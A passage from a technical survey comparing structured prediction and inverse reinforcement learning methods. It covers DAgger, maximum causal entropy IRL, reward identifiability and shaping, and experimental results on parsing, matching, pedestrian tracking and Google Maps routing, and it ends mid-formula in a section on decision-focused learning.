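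*IQ-Learn* (2021) uses the soft version for general MDPs. It proves that q and r correspond one to one for a fixed policy, so the learner can fit q directly and work out the reward afterwards, without solving a planning problem for each new reward.

### Where the sum goes

The bijection moves the sum out of the training loss and into the function that the model has to learn, but doesn't make the sum any easier to compute. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has to represent both the immediate reward and the value of all possible futures, with only the past as input.

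A model that pairs off the words of a sentence in order can be hard to match to a CRF over matchings, because its first step must use the CRF's pair probabilities, which depend on permanents. In the three-word example, the first word pairs with the word in its own position with probability 0.754, as before. Given that, the second word does so with probability 0.881, and the third with probability 1. The product is 0.664, which is the CRF's probability for the identity matching.

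If a program could compute these step probabilities quickly and exactly for any scores, it could multiply them along one matching to get that matching's probability. Dividing the matching's exponentiated score by this probability would give Z, which is the permanent. Exact next-step prediction is therefore #P-hard for matchings. The prediction becomes easy if a maximum replaces the soft value, because the Hungarian algorithm finds the best way to finish any partial matching.

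A model can avoid the difficulty by normalising over the unused words at each step, using only the score of the current pair. For twenty words, this takes 210 scores per demonstration. But this is a different model, in which the identity now has probability 0.42 and the order of the words matters. The three matchings with one word in the same position have equal scores, but their probabilities are 0.155, 0.155 and 0.106.

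For matchings, the randomised algorithm for the permanent could also estimate the step probabilities. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) gives a distribution for which even approximating them is intractable. Each string in it is a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Checking a string is easy, so a fast scoring function exists. The probability of the next symbol is the total weight of strings that begin with the prefix followed by that symbol, divided by the total weight of strings that begin with the prefix.

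Any Boolean formula can be modified so that it always has a solution, but has one whose first value is "true" if and only if the original formula has a solution. A model that could tell whether "true" has a probability above zero would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast autoregressive model can do this for all lengths unless its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length. More data or computation in training would not help, since the theorem applies even to the best possible parameters.

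One solution is to let the model generate hidden symbols before the output, much as current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model could then choose the values first and write a formula that they satisfy. The drawback is that the probability of an output becomes a sum over all the hidden strings that could have led to it.

Lin and colleagues also tried a compromise, multiplying an ordinary language model's probability for a text by the exponential of a learned correction. This improved the fit on all three of their datasets by a small but statistically significant amount.

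### Errors that compound

A next-step model is trained only on correct prefixes, but when it makes predictions, it has to continue from its own earlier predictions, including any mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a program labels a sequence in which the correct label never changes. It copies the previous label correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a mistake, every label is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. Over twenty steps, the program gets 1.9 labels wrong on average, compared with the 0.2 expected from its error rate in training.

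Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a classifier with error rate ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. They propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains on the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's trajectories.
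2. Run the classifier and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new classifier.
5. Go back to line 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return the classifier that does best on validation data.

With enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the expert is about uTε, where ε is the error of the best single classifier on all the states collected and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If one mistake can raise the cost of every later step, even with the expert in control, u is proportional to T and the guarantee is no better than before.

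In a kart-racing game, extra laps of expert driving didn't stop the cloned controller from falling off the track. The laps were nearly identical, and few showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller no longer fell off.

Structured prediction is an especially convenient case for this method. Ross and colleagues call it a "degenerate" form of imitation learning, because an action's only effect is to become an input to later steps. In handwriting recognition, the correct next letter is the same whatever the program predicted for the previous ones, so the training data can supply the expert's answers. In parsing, the trainer would have to work out which action is best after a mistake. A classifier that read each handwritten letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and training with its correct value, raised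 this to 83.6 per cent. DAgger reached 85.5 per cent with the same inputs.

This treatment of structured prediction came from SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu published in 2009 in *Search-based structured prediction*. SEARN starts with a policy that takes each step from the correct output. In every round, it runs the current policy, tries each possible action in the states it reaches, and measures the loss after the current policy has finished the output. It then trains a classifier to choose actions with low final loss and mixes this classifier into the policy, which eventually no longer needs the correct output.

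SEARN can weigh each wrong action by how much harm it does, whereas DAgger needs only to be given the right action. On handwriting recognition, SEARN did about as well as DAgger when each new classifier got a large share of the mixture. In a platform game, where early actions have more influence on later states, DAgger did better than every version of SEARN that Ross and colleagues tried.

### Is next-token training short-sighted?

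Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that training on correct prefixes can keep a model from learning to plan. In their test, several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single successor. But training supplies the correct first step before the model predicts the second, so the model can learn the later steps without using the goal. The trained models did no better than picking a path at random.

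Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is not short-sighted, because the scores that minimise it include the soft value of the future. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of reaching the minimum. This seems right, but it means accepting much of the objection, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable scores exist, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn them.

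Compounding errors would also disappear if the model matched the true distribution exactly. Real models always have some error left, and one remedy is to train them on their own output as well. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called energy-based fine-tuning. For each piece of training text, the model generates several eight-token continuations. A frozen copy of the original model converts each of these, and the real continuation, into a vector of features taken from its internal layers. Training then moves the average features of the generated continuations towards those of the real text.

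This is feature matching, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but with a language model supplying the features. A continuation gets a higher reward if its features are close to the real ones and a lower reward if they resemble those of the other continuations, which keeps the model from writing the same thing every time. The experiments don't penalise divergence from the original model. If they did, the ideal solution would be the original probabilities times the exponential of a weighted sum of features, which is the maximum entropy model starting from the original model instead of equal probabilities.

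The table gives the best results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 programming questions with answers. The reinforcement learning method rewards code that passes its tests.

| Training | First answer correct (%) | One of 16 answers correct (%) | Next-token loss on new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 |
| Next-token prediction | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 |
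| Reinforcement learning | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning had a lower next-token loss than training on that loss directly. Ordinary training had evidently stopped well short of the minimum, which fits Blondel and colleagues' explanation. On raw code without questions, the two methods had almost the same next-token loss (0.499 and 0.501), but energy-based fine-tuning still produced more correct programs. Jelassi and colleagues have tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each update is slower than in ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate text first.

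## Where the equivalence stops

The result of a parser's action is certain, but a driver who heads for a ferry may find that it isn't running. Suppose the main road to a town takes 3 hours. The ferry runs on half of all days, and the ferry route takes 1 hour when the ferry is running and 11 hours when it isn't. The reward is minus the number of hours, so the ferry route has an average reward of −6 and the main road, with a reward of −3, is the better choice.

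### Random transitions

For random transitions, the original version of maximum entropy IRL multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by q(ζ), the product of the transition probabilities along it:

P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(R(ζ)) / Z

The last column of the table gives the probabilities under maximum causal entropy IRL, a later model that corrects this one.

| Trajectory | Reward | q | q × exp(reward) | Probability | Corrected probability |
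| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main road | −3 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.213 | 0.953 |
| Ferry, running | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1839 | 0.787 | 0.024 |
| Ferry, not running | −11 | 0.5 | 0.000008 | 0.00004 | 0.024 |

In the original model, the driver chooses the ferry on 79 per cent of trips and finds it running almost every time, which no driver could achieve. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that, under any policy, a trajectory containing a transition of probability ε has probability at most ε.

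The error comes from how the model scores an action with several possible results:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The ferry's score is log(½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻¹¹) = −1.69, the same as for a route that always takes 1.69 hours. The score would still be −1.69 if the wait for the next ferry were a week. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls such scores optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour. In his derivation, each step succeeds with a probability of exp(reward), and the formula gives the probability of a trajectory given that every step succeeded. If a past journey went well, it is sound to infer that the ferry was probably running, but this is a bad way to choose a route because the traveller doesn't yet know whether the ferry will run.

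Fitting this model to data distorts the reward. Suppose the driver's true cost is 1 per hour and the driver takes the main road on 95.3 per cent of trips, so the average journey is 3.14 hours. At a cost of 1 per hour, the model predicts an average of 1.43 hours, so training lowers the cost to about 0.12 per hour, where the two averages match. If the choice is between routes that always take 3 hours and 5 hours, the fitted model gives a 56 per cent probability of taking the quicker one, but the real driver takes it 88 per cent of the time.

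Maximum margin planning avoids this problem because it scores policies by their expected feature counts, so the ferry route counts as 6 hours.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected the model in 2010. A trajectory's entropy comes partly from the driver's choices and partly from the transitions. A driver who always takes the ferry makes no random choices, yet the ferry's unreliability still contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69. Osa and colleagues call this "bonus entropy", and it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy leaves it out and counts only the choices:

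H(π) = average of −[log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)]

Maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the policy with the largest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature counts. The reward weights w are again the Lagrange multipliers for matching the counts. For fixed weights, the policy has to maximise its expected reward plus its causal entropy, which we can solve backwards from the end. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing in the best way, the policy in s must maximise

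Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)]

with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes log π(a | s) equal to Q(s, a) plus a constant, so

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

and the maximum is V(s). One step earlier, the driver has to act before finding out which state comes next, so the value of an action includes the average of V over the possible next states:

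Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The expectation is now outside the logarithm. The ferry gets a score of −6 and the main road −3, which gives the corrected probabilities in the table.

When transitions are deterministic, the average has only one term, and Gleave and Toyer show that the model is then the maximum entropy model, with the same formula as a conditional random field (CRF). With random transitions, the probability of a whole trajectory is

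P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(R(ζ) − V(s₁)) × (a correction for each transition)

The correction is exp(average V(s′) − actual V(s′)). For a ferry that turns out to be running, it is exp(−6 + 1) = e⁻⁵, so the trajectory gets no credit for the lucky outcome. Because of these corrections, the model no longer has a partition function that sums exponentiated rewards over complete trajectories. The locally normalised form of the CRF still applies, with the soft value of the future included in each step's score. The backward and forward passes still work, as does the update by observed minus expected feature counts. Gleave and Toyer note that this update matches the likelihood gradient only if random outcomes occur in the demonstrations as often as their probabilities imply, which is only approximately true of a finite sample.

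The 2008 formula for random transitions rested on a heuristic argument, and Snoswell and colleagues later gave it a proper derivation. They look for the distribution p over trajectories that matches the demonstrated feature counts and is closest to q, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Σ p(ζ) [log p(ζ) − log q(ζ)]

This is the maximum entropy problem with log p(ζ) − log q(ζ) in place of log p(ζ). Solving it with Lagrange multipliers in the same way gives p(ζ) proportional to q(ζ) exp(w · f(ζ)), as in the 2008 formula. If q is the same for every trajectory, the two problems have the same solution.

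Snoswell and colleagues interpret p as a policy that can change over time, but the ferry example contradicts this because the minimisation covers every distribution over trajectories, including those that change how often the ferry runs. If p must keep the true transition probabilities, the divergence becomes minus the causal entropy, and the solution is maximum causal entropy IRL. The derivation therefore supports the 2008 formula as a description of trajectories, but not as a model of someone weighing risks.

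### Unknown transitions

The soft value recursion requires information about where each action leads, including actions the demonstrator never took. This information is available in parsing but may not be in robotics.

One solution is to try the actions and observe the results. Guided cost learning does this, but Gleave and Toyer note that it builds on the formula for deterministic transitions. Zeng and colleagues use the causal model instead. In each round, their algorithm improves the policy by one step, samples one trajectory from the policy and one from the demonstrations, and moves the reward weights by the difference between their feature counts. The number of rounds needed to get within a tolerance ε of a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) grows as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many rounds. With a linear reward, any stationary point is a global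 optimum. The guarantee covers only how well the reward fits the demonstrations, so the learned reward may still not be the true one. The learner also needs a simulator or a real environment to practise in.

If only recordings are available, the learner has to estimate the transitions from them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) extends maximum causal entropy IRL to estimate the reward and the transitions together. The demonstrator's choices are evidence about both, but they can be ambiguous. For example, someone who avoids the ferry may know that it seldom runs, or may dislike boats.

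A wrong estimate can badly distort the cost that the learner infers. Suppose the learner believes that the ferry runs on 90 per cent of days, so that the ferry route takes 2 hours on average. The driver still takes the main road on 95 per cent of trips. A cost per hour can explain this only if it is −3, which would mean that the driver enjoys long journeys.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard models of demonstrators have no general tolerance for errors in the transition probabilities. However small the error, there are true rewards for which the learner infers a reward with different optimal policies.

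### Rewards that have to work elsewhere

A parser only has to produce correct trees, but people often want a learned reward to keep working when the environment changes. For deterministic transitions, the previous section recovered the reward from the action scores as r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′). Suppose we add a number c(s) to the score of every action in state s. V(s) rises by c(s) too, so the probabilities exp(q(s, a) − V(s)) stay the same, but the reward becomes

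r′(s, a) = q(s, a) + c(s) − V(s′) − c(s′) = r(s, a) + c(s) − c(s′)

This is potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory, all the added terms cancel except c(s₁) and the c of the terminal state. With a single destination, every route from the same start therefore gains the same amount, so c cannot be recovered from any number of demonstrations on that map.

Suppose a driver can reach a city either by motorway or by taking a hill road to a village and then a second road to the city. Reward B in the table is reward A with c = 2 at the village and 0 elsewhere.

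| | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the motorway | −2 | −2 |
| Taking the hill road | −1 | −3 |
| Going on from the village | −3 | −1 |
| Probability of the motorway | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the motorway after a tunnel opens | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Both rewards give the hill route a total of −4, so they fit any set of demonstrations equally well. If a tunnel then opens and the hill road leads straight to the city, the hill road becomes the better choice under reward A, but the motorway is still better under reward B.

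The two rewards predict different behaviour because reward B's −3 for taking the hill road still includes −c(village), although the road no longer goes to the village. If the learner stored the shaping term as a function of the state reached, the term would become −c(city) = 0 and both rewards would predict the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping in this form leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any transitions.

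But letting the reward depend on the next state creates another ambiguity, because only the reward's average over next states affects behaviour. A reward of 194 when the ferry is running and −206 when it isn't also averages −6. If the ferry now runs on 51 per cent of days, this average rises to −2 and the ferry beats the main road, whereas the average of the original rewards rises only to −5.9. Skalse and Abate prove that, with rewards this unrestricted, demonstrations in one environment cannot guarantee the right optimal policies after any change in the transitions. The same applies to nearly any change in the discount factor γ, because shaping then has the form c(s) − γc(s′) and no longer cancels when γ changes.

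The reward is easier to identify if it depends only on the state. Shaping can then change it only when c(s) − γc(s′) is the same for every action in s, so all the states that can follow s must have the same c. Gleave and Toyer show that, for deterministic transitions, this determines the reward up to a constant if every pair of states is linked by a chain in which each state and the next can both follow some common state. A grid where every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this condition because, if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, all the squares reachable in one move from a given square have the same colour. Adding an action that stays in place makes the grid meet the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robotics and Atari benchmarks meet it.

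### Demonstrations in several environments

Watching the driver again after the tunnel opens would distinguish reward A from reward B. The old map gives the combined cost of the hill route's two stages, which is 4, and the new one gives the cost of the first stage alone. Cao and colleagues' theorem about sufficiently different environments uses the same idea, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives similar results for linear rewards and for transitions known only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward recovered from two experts under sufficiently different transitions transfers to any other transitions. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes in the transitions, so it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's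 result, which allows rewards as extreme as 194 and −206.

Structured prediction already has this variety, because the rule weights have to fit every sentence in the treebank. A change to the weights is harmless if it makes no difference on any sentence of the kind the parser will process.

In IRL, someone has to collect demonstrations under different transitions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the transitions under which the expert demonstrates. After a warm-up that tries each available environment in turn, the learner picks the one where the expert's choices should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After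 the warm-up, this rate does not depend on how many environments there are. A new environment can add error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce this error.

The experiment testing this used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of transitions, after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments differed from each other either to a similar degree or to varying degrees.

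| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL in a single environment transferred worse than behavioural cloning, which doesn't learn a reward. This result counts against the argument that rewards transfer better than policies, but the test was hard for IRL because every state and action had its own feature. Nothing learned about one muddy road, for example, would have applied to another.

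In another test with 100 random mazes, the active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than the others.

### What each method assumes about mistakes

The hinge loss does not model how mistakes happen. It assumes that some weights score nearly every demonstration above its alternatives, and it penalizes each shortfall. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes maximum margin methods as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. When a driver is nearly indifferent between three routes, the hinge loss can be smallest when all the weights are zero, as an earlier example showed.

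Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy IRL assume that mistakes are random and that worse ones are rarer. Suppose instead that a driver's mistakes come from inattention. The slower of two routes takes one hour longer on half of all trips and ten hours longer on the other half. The driver picks a route at random on one trip in ten and takes the quicker one on the rest, and so takes the slower route 5 per cent of the time in both cases.

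When the cost of an hour is the only weight, maximum likelihood estimates it at 0.42. The estimate has to be low to fit the ten-hour mistakes, so the model predicts the quicker route on only 60 per cent of the one-hour trips, when the true figure is 95 per cent. The hinge loss, with a loss of 1 for a wrong route, gives a cost of 1. Both methods still rank the routes correctly. If the longer detour takes twenty hours instead of ten, the likelihood estimate falls to 0.17 and the hinge estimate to 0.05, because a few mistakes with very large losses now dominate the hinge loss. In a model with other features, such as tolls, a cost of time this low could easily lead to the wrong route.

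A model with a separate reward for each route would fit this driver perfectly by giving both detours a reward of −log 19 ≈ −2.94. It would choose the right route every time, but it would treat a one-hour delay and a ten-hour delay as equally bad.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors each model tolerates when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and the reward is unrestricted. The model behind policy matching leads to a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state is optimal, which is true of the inattentive driver. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how consistent the demonstrator is. The same is true of maximum causal entropy IRL. A model in which the demonstrator is always optimal tolerates no errors. This last result does not apply directly to the hinge loss, which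 permits shortfalls.

Villin and colleagues give a milder result for transfer. If the expert departs from the learner's model, for instance by being less consistent than assumed, the bounds grow in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

Real people depart from these models systematically. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, which can reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer. A learner could try to infer the pattern of mistakes along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to tell the mistakes from the reward. For example, a driver who always takes the slowest route may enjoy driving, or may hate it and plan very badly.

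## Accuracy and cost in experiments

In one of the most direct comparisons of the training objectives, Neu and Szepesvári (2009) trained the same parser with the perceptron and with their five IRL algorithms, on Wall Street Journal sentences of up to 15 words from the Penn Treebank. Every version used the same grammar, with 639 symbols and 3,392 rule weights to train, and each weight started at the logarithm of its rule's relative frequency in the treebank.

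The baseline is a parser that keeps these starting scores. Neu and Szepesvári call it the maximum likelihood parser because relative frequencies maximise the joint probability of the sentences and their trees. Their comparison also includes conditional random field (CRF) training, which maximises the probability of the trees given the sentences, and which they call maximum entropy IRL. They approximated its partition function with the 50 best parses of each sentence.

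They divided the treebank into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives the averages, in per cent:

| Training method | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 | Trees exactly right | F1 with regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin | 88.45 | 0.78 | 52.05 | 87.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 88.28 | 0.63 | 51.94 | 88.16 |
| Policy matching | 88.26 | 1.07 | 48.94 | 88.46 |
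| Perceptron | 87.86 | 0.61 | 49.68 | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 87.84 | 0.73 | 49.88 | 86.09 |
| Relative frequencies | 86.12 | 0.80 | 48.45 | 86.12 |

Maximum margin, maximum entropy and policy matching did not differ significantly, but all three were significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL. The gaps between the top three were less than 0.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.1, so ten parts were unlikely to show a significant difference between them. The projection algorithm did worse than the baseline, with an F1 of 76.8 against 84.5 on the usual test set.

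On the single treebank section used as that test set, regularised policy matching did better than maximum entropy, removing 26.5 per cent of the baseline's F1 error compared with 20.7 per cent. In the ten-part test, the figures were 16.9 and 14.7 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Neu and Szepesvári warn that testing only on that single section, as is common in the field, can lead to false conclusions.

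The step size mattered more than the choice between the top methods. When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/k, where k is the pass number, maximum margin training reached an F1 of 86.30 on the usual test set and maximum entropy reached 87.20. With a constant step size, they reached 88.03 and 87.27. The amount of data mattered even more, since going from one section of training data to twenty raised the F1 of both methods by about 17 points.

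A hundred passes through the training data took about 8 hours for maximum margin and 13 for maximum entropy. The extra time comes from searching for the 50 best parses, which likelihood training doesn't require. A sentence has finitely many trees, and CKY can add them all up if its maximums are replaced with sums. Neu and Szepesvári thought the full sum was intractable because an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories. So we can't judge exact likelihood training by the 13 hours or the F1 of 88.28. Neu and Szepesvári cite a CRF parser by Finkel and colleagues that reached 90.9 on sentences of the same length, at two hours per pass, but it had a much richer set of features.

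### Fisher consistency

The hinge loss is not Fisher consistent, so minimizing it can fail to give the best prediction even with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. In the earlier three-word example from Fathony and colleagues, the identity matching is correct with probability 0.4, and each of the two matchings that leave no word in the same position is correct with probability 0.3. The best prediction is the identity, but minimizing the hinge loss doesn't give it a higher score than the other matchings.

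To see why, give every same-position pair a score of s, between 0 and 1, and every other pair a score of 0. When the identity is the demonstration, loss-augmented search finds a matching that gets all three pairs wrong and scores 3s less, so the hinge loss is 3 − 3s. When either of the other two matchings is the demonstration, the search finds the identity, which also gets three pairs wrong but scores 3s more. The hinge loss is then 3 + 3s, and the average is

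0.4 × (3 − 3s) + 0.6 × (3 + 3s) = 3 + 0.6s

The average hinge loss is smallest at s = 0, where all six matchings tie, although any positive s would predict the identity. If the identity had probability p, the average would be 3 + 3(1 − 2p)s, which falls as s rises only if p is more than one half. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore selects the identity here only if it has a majority, even though being the most common matching should be enough.

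Likelihood training would set s to about 0.18, where the model gives each same-position pair its true probability of 0.4. The model gets the probabilities of whole matchings wrong, assigning the identity only 0.24, but the identity is still the most probable matching.

The damage in this example is small. Choosing at random among the tied matchings gives 2 wrong pairs on average, compared with 1.8 for the identity. Real models also have limited data and restricted scores, so experiments are needed to show whether consistency helps in practice.

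### Ranking and image matching

Petterson and colleagues looked for such an effect in 2009 by comparing likelihood and maximum margin training on two kinds of matching. One was ranking search results, where the program matches documents to positions in a list. The three ranking datasets each had 50 to 106 queries and 16,140 to 74,170 query-document pairs that people had rated for relevance.

Summing over all orders of a long list is infeasible, so training used random subsets of two or three documents, which have only two or six possible orders. The trained model can rank a list of any length by sorting the documents' scores. The maximum margin method, DORM, used the same model and subsets.

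Likelihood training performed about as well as DORM or better. On a medical dataset, it also gained more from extra training subsets, as a consistent method should. The effect was modest, since both methods' scores for the top-ranked document stayed between about 0.53 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Petterson and colleagues advise caution about the ranking results because of known problems with the datasets. They also compared their method with other groups' published scores, but those comparisons involve many differences besides the objective.

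Their other task was to match 20 points on a silhouette between sheared copies of the same image. They trained on up to 500 pairs of images and tested on another 500. With enough training pairs, likelihood training seemed to have a slight advantage. This is weak evidence, because all 200 images came from one silhouette and they estimated the likelihood gradient from random samples of matchings.

The difference in training time was much clearer. The table gives seconds per training example:

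| Items per side | Likelihood | Maximum margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 |
| 20 | 36.03 | 0.93 |

For three to five items, the program listed every matching, and likelihood training was slightly faster than maximum margin at three and four. For 20 items, it had to sample matchings. At these rates, 500 pairs of images would take five hours with likelihood training and eight minutes with maximum margin. Petterson and colleagues themselves say that maximum margin is likely to be preferable for large matchings, even if it is less accurate.

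### Adversarial matching

In 2018, Fathony and colleagues proposed a Fisher consistent method that doesn't require computing the permanent. A predictor and an adversary each choose a distribution over matchings. The adversary's matching counts as the right answer, so the predictor tries to minimise the expected number of wrong pairs and the adversary tries to maximise it. The adversary's expected feature counts must equal those of the training data. Maximum entropy IRL imposes the same constraint but selects the most even distribution that satisfies it, whereas the adversary selects the one that is hardest to predict.

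The weights are again the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint. For given weights, the loss on one example is

min over predictors, max over adversaries, of the average of [L + score of the adversary's matching] − score of the demonstration

where L is the number of pairs on which the two players differ. If the predictor always had to choose the demonstration, this would be the hinge loss. Since the predictor may choose something better, the adversarial loss is never larger than the hinge loss.

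In the three-word example, the averages are:

| Score of each same-position pair | Hinge loss | Likelihood loss | Adversarial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 0.18 | 3.11 | 1.77 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.21 | 1.80 |

The adversarial loss is smallest at a score of 1, which predicts the identity. The loss there is 1.8, which equals the average number of wrong pairs in that prediction.

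The game is easier to solve than the permanent is to compute, even though each player has n! matchings to mix, because the expected number of wrong pairs and the feature counts depend only on each pair's probability. Each player can therefore choose an n × n table of pair probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to one. Every such table corresponds to some mixture of matchings, so optimising over n² numbers per player solves the same game.

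Fathony and colleagues tested the method on tracking pedestrians in video, where the program matches the people in one frame with those in the next. Extra "invisible" places allow people to enter or leave the picture. They always trained on one video and tested on another. The table gives the proportion of correct pairs for the version that uses pair probabilities:

| Training video | Test video | Adversarial | Structured support vector machine |
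| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus | Stadtmitte | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Stadtmitte | Campus | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Bahnhof | Sunnyday | 0.754 | 0.729 |
| Pedcross2 | Sunnyday | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| Sunnyday | Bahnhof | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| Pedcross2 | Bahnhof | 0.763 | 0.731 |
| Bahnhof | Pedcross2 | 0.714 | 0.701 |
| Sunnyday | Pedcross2 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

The adversarial method's lead was statistically significant on every combination except the two with Campus and Stadtmitte. The test may overstate the significance because successive frames of a video are very similar.

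Fathony and colleagues credit the improvement to Fisher consistency. They may be right, but the theorem assumes unrestricted scores, and this tracker had only 48 features. The adversarial method also smooths its objective, which could help by itself. Likelihood training is also consistent, so it would have been a useful comparison, but they considered it impractical at this size and didn't run it.

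With 50 training examples and 34 elements per frame, the adversarial method took 9.79 seconds to train and the support vector machine took 0.31. At 12 elements, the times were 1.96 and 0.22 seconds. Some of the difference is because the adversarial method was written in MATLAB and the support vector machine in C++. The adversarial method also does more computation in each update, because it repeatedly adjusts tables until each row and column adds up to one, while the support vector machine runs the Hungarian algorithm once per example.

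### Routes on Google Maps

For parsing, maximum margin and maximum entropy came out about equal. They did not in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which compares IRL methods on recorded trips in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of car trips for which the planner returned exactly the route that the driver took:

| Training method | Linear reward | Separate reward for each road segment | Neural network | Network plus separate rewards |
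| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

Bayesian IRL here gives each turn a probability based on its reward plus that of the best continuation, as policy matching does. The paper introduces the receding horizon method, which uses soft values for a fixed number of steps and the best route after that. With no soft steps it becomes maximum margin planning, with one it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with an unlimited number it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

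Maximum margin was the least accurate method with every type of reward. All the models started from hand-tuned costs, which got 42.7 per cent of routes right, and with a linear reward maximum margin did slightly worse than that. The paper attributes this weakness to noise in real data. Noise may also explain why the parsing results were different, since drivers making the same trip often choose different routes, whereas a treebank gives each sentence one tree.

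The type of reward made a larger difference than the choice among the three probabilistic methods. Ten soft steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy, so summing over all complete routes was unnecessary here. The loss in maximum entropy training also jumped suddenly when costs came close to zero, where the partition function can become infinite. The team had to choose starting points and step sizes carefully to avoid this, so the results partly reflect tuning. The models also had a good hand-made starting point, which a new application may lack.

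### Recent work on routing and scheduling

In operations research, a program often forecasts prices or costs, and a planner then uses the forecast to make a decision. Decision-focused learning trains the program to produce forecasts that lead to good decisions, instead of accurate forecasts. A standard loss for this is SPO+ ("smart predict, then optimise"). *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) traces SPO+ to the structured hinge loss.

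The connection is easy to see in the battery problem of *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), where a planner decides when to buy and sell electricity. Let J(p, z) be the profit of schedule z at the true prices p, let p̂ be the forecast, and let z* be the best schedule at the true prices. The regret of z is the profit it gives up, J(p, z*) − J(p, z). Rearranging the paper's definition of SPO+ gives

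max over z of [2J(p̂, z) + regret of z] − 2J(p̂, z*)

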